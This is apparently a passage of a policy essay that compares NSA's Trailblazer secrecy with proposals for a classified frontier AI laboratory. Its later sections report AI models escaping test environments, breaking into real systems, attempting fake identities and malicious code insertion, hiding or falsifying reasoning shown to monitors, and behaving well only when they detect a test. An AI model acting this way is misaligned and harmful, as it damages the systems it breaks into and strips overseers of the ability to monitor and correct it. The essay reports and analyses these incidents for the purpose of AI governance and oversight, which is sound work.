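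The new rules took effect on June 30, 2011, as *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. The rules direct agencies to cooperate with the auditors "to the fullest extent possible." Agencies may not refuse a request just because the intelligence budget pays for a program, and they must justify a denial in writing.

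However, the directive says agencies should generally withhold information under the intelligence committees' oversight when an audit concerns core intelligence work, which includes collection, analytical techniques and intelligence funding. An audit of a future Trailblazer would need information about all three, so an agency could usually refuse to provide it. In testimony for the fiscal 2023 budget, McClanahan, a lawyer who specializes in national security cases, said that what remained open to the auditors was "basically nothing." That is a little too strong, because the directive opens some administrative matters to them, including government-wide programs, but it is close to right for a program like Trailblazer.

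Congress later made an exception for the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites. A 2016 provision of the U.S. Code covers the auditors' access to cost, schedule and performance information on the office's programs when certain committees require an assessment. Congress lacked this kind of information in a usable form for Trailblazer. It is hard to see why the auditors could have it for spy satellites but not for a database.

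### What secrecy protects

The main counterargument is that secrecy protects intelligence methods. If the NSA had published the results of Trailblazer's tests, a foreign government could have learned which kinds of traffic the agency could not process and switched to those. The NSA could then have lost a source without knowing why. This is a strong reason to hide how well a system works against particular targets, but a much weaker reason to hide a missed deadline or excessive labor rates, and no reason to keep out auditors who have clearances.

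Another defense of secrecy is that it protects long projects from political swings. HARVEST took seven years, from IBM's first approach in 1955 to delivery. It went over budget and had distinguished critics, and a public fight might have ended it early.

The NSA was also paying for LIGHTNING, a five-year research program that President Eisenhower had approved to make computers a thousand times faster. According to Hogan, one of its main technologies never became as fast as hoped and ordinary transistors overtook another, but the program pushed industry toward faster circuits. A hostile politician could easily have made it look like a waste of money during the work.

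These examples are consistent with the defense, but neither history says that secrecy saved the projects. Trailblazer had the same protection, and the NSA used the time badly. Secrecy also didn't protect the program from new managers inside the agency, who kept redesigning it.

Secrecy can also make it harder to learn from a project years later. The NSA prepared a series of reports on LIGHTNING in 1962, but when Hogan looked for them in 1986, he found only two, both in Snyder's files. If the reports had been public, university libraries would probably have had copies.

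### Whose account survives

Most insider accounts of Trailblazer come from people who lost the argument over it. ThinThread's builders, Roark and Drake had strong reasons to speak out, and Gorman's anonymous sources included people unhappy with the program. An engineer who thought Trailblazer was a reasonable attempt had less reason to call a reporter and could have lost a clearance by doing so.

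The NSA wrote a detailed defense. Its comments and the auditors' replies take up about fifty pages of the 2004 audit, but the censor removed nearly all of the agency's reasoning, including almost everything in two annexes. The missing arguments may be weak, or they may be the agency's strongest, because a good technical defense would have had to describe how much traffic each system could handle. The censor also removed much of the opposing evidence, including the auditors' comparison of the systems.

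The bias affects some conclusions more than others. Hayden admitted the delays and the overrun, and said that the NSA had relied too much on industry. The NSA's own inspector general found poor management of a support contract, and the agency's papers record the postponed milestone. The case for blaming Trailblazer's size and the NSA's weak management would therefore hold without anything the complainants said. The claims that ThinThread could have done the whole job, or that managers suppressed studies to protect Trailblazer, depend much more on the losing side's accounts and on documents the public cannot read.

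The evidence about HARVEST has the opposite bias, because both histories come from inside the NSA. They describe failures such as NOMAD fairly openly, but an agency is more likely to declassify the story of a machine it is proud of. Other secret projects may have failed without leaving any public record.

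## What a classified AI laboratory would share with the NSA

Trailblazer is relevant to AI policy because some people want the US government to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the time, in a classified laboratory that it runs or controls. Like Trailblazer, such a laboratory would attempt something technically hard, and only people with clearances could check the work.

### Who has proposed one

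Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a classified AI laboratory in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He argued that AI would soon determine military power and that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies. He expected officials to be debating a government-led project by 2026 or 2027, and the leading companies to join it.

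That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as smart as people. Tong reports in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy.

Little of this had happened by May 2026, when Dubach compared the essay with events in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Most of the technical forecasts he examined were on track, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry to start a project. The nearest official program was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin in November 2025. In the order, he compared the mission's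 urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers.

The Pentagon came closer to taking control of a company in early 2026. During a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make businesses accept government contracts. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Fortune calling this "a sort of soft nationalization." The Pentagon then cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Running a finished model on a classified network is a much smaller step than developing one there.

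By the autumn, the loudest calls for nationalization came from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to oligarchs. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) added that he would never support bailing out the owners. Traders Union's *U.S. AI stake proposal gains cross-party backing as labs approach flotations* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a one-time 50 percent stock tax on major AI companies, which would give the government votes on their boards, and that Trump also favored public stakes. Public ownership does not require secrecy, since a government that owned half of a company could order it to disclose more.

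Congress was mostly considering regulation. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that three other bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. All three bills would leave development with the companies.

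A secret laboratory could also emerge gradually, without a law creating it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, and the government became the main outside user, the companies would in practice be close to classified laboratories.

### The critics' arguments

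Supporters of a government project expect it to improve security, reduce racing between companies, and have elected officials make decisions instead of executives. The last point has some support from employees who told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined the idea in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). The paper agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but says it might make the race with China worse. It finds the effect on security unclear. Its main objection is that one project would concentrate too much power in a few hands.

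In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the belief motivating a race to superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If the belief is true, a rival has a strong reason to attack the leading project before it succeeds. The builders might also lose control of the system, and the winning government would gain enough power to threaten its own democracy.

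Others object to comparing AI to the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argued that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer pointed out that every major technological revolution has produced calls for central management or public ownership. That history is a reason to be wary of such calls, but it does not show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies.

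The NSA's history can help in judging whether a secret laboratory would notice and correct its mistakes, but it has little bearing on how China would respond.

### Where the two would be alike

Anyone can test a released AI model by paying for access, and thousands of people do. A classified laboratory would choose its testers from a much smaller group. Congress could require some testing. The AIP's entry on the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill of July 2026 that would have the agency responsible for nuclear weapons set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. But outsiders could not repeat a secret test, so a dispute about a model's safety could last as long as the one about whether ThinThread could scale.

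The head of a merged AI project could also shut down rival teams, as Hayden could drop ThinThread because he controlled both it and Trailblazer. When there are several companies, one can pursue an idea that another has rejected, and their results can be compared. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that models had escaped from test environments, which suggests that the problem was not one company's bad engineering.

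But competition can also make companies less careful. Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public, said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety this way but worried that it would. A single project would remove the pressure from American competitors, though its managers would still worry about China.

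Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees there receive no stock until they have stayed for six, so he gave up his shares by leaving, although he kept some from his earlier job at OpenAI. In a classified laboratory he could still have resigned, but publicly explaining why might have been a crime if he revealed secrets. Thomas Drake's case shows that even a largely failed prosecution can do the defendant serious harm.

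The laboratory's director, the president and Congress could each stop the work, but that does not guarantee that any of them would. Trailblazer continued for five years after its first bad review. OpenAI acted much faster in 2026, pausing training of its most capable models on September 20 after a security failure and resuming on October 1. But it stopped voluntarily and decided for itself when to restart. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that AI agents had got out despite upgrades made after a previous attack.

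Hiring might be harder than it was for the NSA in 2000. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000, while AI companies pay their best researchers many times that, largely in stock. A company running the laboratory for the government could pay more, but most of the staff would still need clearances, which normally require US citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but a secret project would still be unable to hire many of the people it wanted, and others would face a long wait.

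### Where the comparison breaks down

Trailblazer's managers had a list of more than 1,000 priorities and no good way to measure progress. AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A classified laboratory could run its model on a public benchmark and publish the score without revealing the model, so Congress would know whether it was funding something that worked.

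Benchmarks are much better at measuring what a model can do than whether people can control it. To assess control, researchers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A model that behaves well because it detects a test can get a good safety score and still be dangerous. A classified laboratory could therefore have excellent evidence of growing capability but poor evidence about safety, and its managers would prefer to show Congress the evidence of capability.

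A laboratory would also start from products that already work, while Trailblazer started from a charter, so the laboratory would be much less likely to spend a billion dollars and produce almost nothing. The more serious danger is that it would build a powerful system and fail to control it. Trailblazer wasted money and may have caused the country to miss intelligence, but its software could not break into a company's computers on its own.

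Private laboratories are secretive too. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for programming and other work, and it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders cannot buy access to these models, so they depend on the companies for information about them. Because the companies already keep some of their work secret, classification would reduce public scrutiny less than if they published everything. Still, a private company is free to publish, and its employees can usually speak without risking prison.

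### What outsiders learned in 2026

The year's accidents show how much that difference matters. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents were found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what models had done. In August, employees collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, discovered that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Among these they found a fourth incident, from January.

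Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found no other case as serious. The method was thorough, but it used Claude to assess the behavior of Claude models, so an independent check was still valuable.

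The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, also noted that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Once Anthropic published this, any other laboratory that used outside partners had a reason to check its own tests. A classified project might have corrected its mistake without warning anyone else.

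Other incidents became public because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published them. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic published it in October alongside an independent report, so readers could compare the two.

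The table estimates what would have become public if the US government had classified the work.

| What the public learned | How it learned | If the work had been classified |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions in British tests | The tester published a report | Cleared testers might have found them, but probably could not have published them |
| Four break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic disclosed them and told the victims | Victims might have noticed a break-in without learning who was responsible |
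| OpenAI's second training pause | OpenAI disclosed it within a week | Probably nothing |
| Anthropic's use of Model 2 | A company report described it | Probably nothing |
| Employees' fears about unreleased models | More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills | Possibly the same, but the sources would have risked prosecution |

Overseers with security clearances could have done some of this work. METR's reviewers, for example, would have needed the same transcripts whether or not they were secret. But other laboratories, customers and voters could benefit only through publication.

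The companies' openness has clear limits, because they chose which cases to explain and when. They have described in detail only a few of the cases covered in September by *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). That month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

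OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders cannot test that system, but because the document is not classified, they know what OpenAI has promised and can ask about it after the next accident.

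### Security and the NSA's own record

The most persuasive reason to classify the work is to stop foreign spies from stealing it. They could steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and run their own copy, or steal its training methods. A government laboratory would have guarded buildings, background checks and help from counterintelligence officers.

The NSA had all of these in 2013, when Snowden took its files. The agency responded with Secure the Net, a program of 40 measures. Congress ordered an audit, and the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the measures in 2016. The auditors found some successes but concluded that the program "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders.

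The failures were basic. According to Federal Times' *Secure the Net initiative found to be an overall failure for NSA*, the NSA had not reduced the number of people with privileged access to sensitive systems. It had not consistently secured its data center machine rooms or locked the server racks that held highly classified data. It had not fully installed software to monitor users. It also could not say exactly how many people had been able to transfer data, because it had kept the lists in spreadsheets that later became corrupted.

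Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, called the progress a "good news" story and said that no agency could eliminate every insider threat. He was right about insider threats, and the auditors had looked at fewer than a fifth of the measures, so the headline's "overall failure" goes too far. But locking a server rack is easy, and the NSA had three years and a strong reason to do it. In August 2016, the month of the audit report, a group called the Shadow Brokers began offering hacking tools allegedly taken from the agency. Some were later used in WannaCry, a worldwide attack that locked people's computers and demanded payment.

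Model weights may be easier to protect than documents because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes, and sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take about 18 days. A laboratory could notice a transfer that long, but it would not notice a researcher who memorized an important training method. The limit on outgoing data works equally well in a private building.

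Secret networks would help with the separate problem of containing models. Anthropic's four break-ins happened because of an accidental internet connection, and a laboratory with no outside connection would have prevented them. OpenAI has since taken its frontier training offline without classifying it. A government laboratory would probably be more secure than a careless company, but much of the gain comes from specific precautions that a regulator could require of everyone.

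### Protection for AI staff

California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. The law protects employees who work on serious accident risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law gives no special protection to an employee who goes to a journalist.

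Its future has depended partly on Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). By December opinion had shifted, and none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

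Senator Charles Grassley introduced a federal counterpart, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would bar employers from punishing workers, including contractors, who report AI security weaknesses or violations of the law to their superiors, regulators or Congress. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and eventually sue.

Neither measure would offer much protection to the staff of a classified laboratory. California cannot make rules for a federal agency's employees, and its attorney general has no right to see federal secrets. The federal bill, written for the AI industry, might help a contractor who reported a danger without revealing classified information, but a useful warning about a secret model would often have to reveal some.

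Staff protections would therefore depend on which agency housed the laboratory. At the NSA, staff would have only the weaker protections for intelligence employees, which do not let them sue. Energy Department employees have the ordinary federal protections and can take classified complaints to an inspector general. Even there, the rules are better suited to reporting lawbreaking or waste than to reporting a prediction. Some insiders told Mills that companies should stop training new models entirely. If an employee of an intelligence agency argued this, a manager could call it a policy disagreement, which the 1998 whistleblower law does not cover.

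### Safeguards and their limits

One proposal is to let independent testers halt the work. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) called for embedded independent reviewers right away. Access alone would not be enough, since the Pentagon's auditors had access to Trailblazer but could not make the NSA follow their advice.

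The timing of the halt also matters. One of the December bills, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. A classified laboratory might never release a model, and so might never need approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, suggests an earlier checkpoint. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

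Permission to train could also expire. If the testers had not approved the next stage within, say, 90 days, work would stop until they did. Trailblazer postponed Milestone B for nine months and kept spending, which at its average rate meant about $150 million. An expiring permit would have given its managers a reason to hurry the review. Testers can be wrong or too cautious, so the laboratory would need a way to appeal, preferably to someone outside it who would have to explain the decision to Congress in writing.

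A protected channel to Congress would help employees whose managers ignored them. They should be able to use it without first telling the director, given what Hayden wrote to his staff about people who took their disagreements to Congress. Getting Congress to act on what they report would be harder. At least a dozen congressional offices were supposed to receive the Trailblazer audit, but the program's funding continued. To act on such reports, the recipients would need cleared technical staff and influence over the budget. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes one committee for both houses, which could build technical expertise. Baird's bipartisan commission would be quicker to set up and could bring in industry experts, but it would presumably close after it reported.

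A second team would preserve something like the rivalry between companies. It would be very expensive if it trained its own frontier models, and it would give spies another target. A cheaper version would receive copies of the main team's models and try to make them misbehave, or test a different method of controlling them. The team would need its own budget and a different boss, because a director whose reputation depended on one approach could otherwise close it. This arrangement would help catch technical errors, but it would do much less to address Forethought's objection, since both teams would still work for the same president.

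Scheduled declassification would let the public learn from mistakes, but the usual periods are much too long for AI. A frontier model would be obsolete even after the ten years the Moynihan commission proposed. A better schedule would depend on the type of information. The laboratory could publish its costs and missed deadlines every year and a summary of each serious accident within about three months, while keeping weights and training methods secret for much longer. It might have to delay an accident report if other systems still had the same weakness. Someone outside the laboratory should decide whether to delay a report, to avoid repeating the Trailblazer audit, where NSA managers helped decide which parts were secret.
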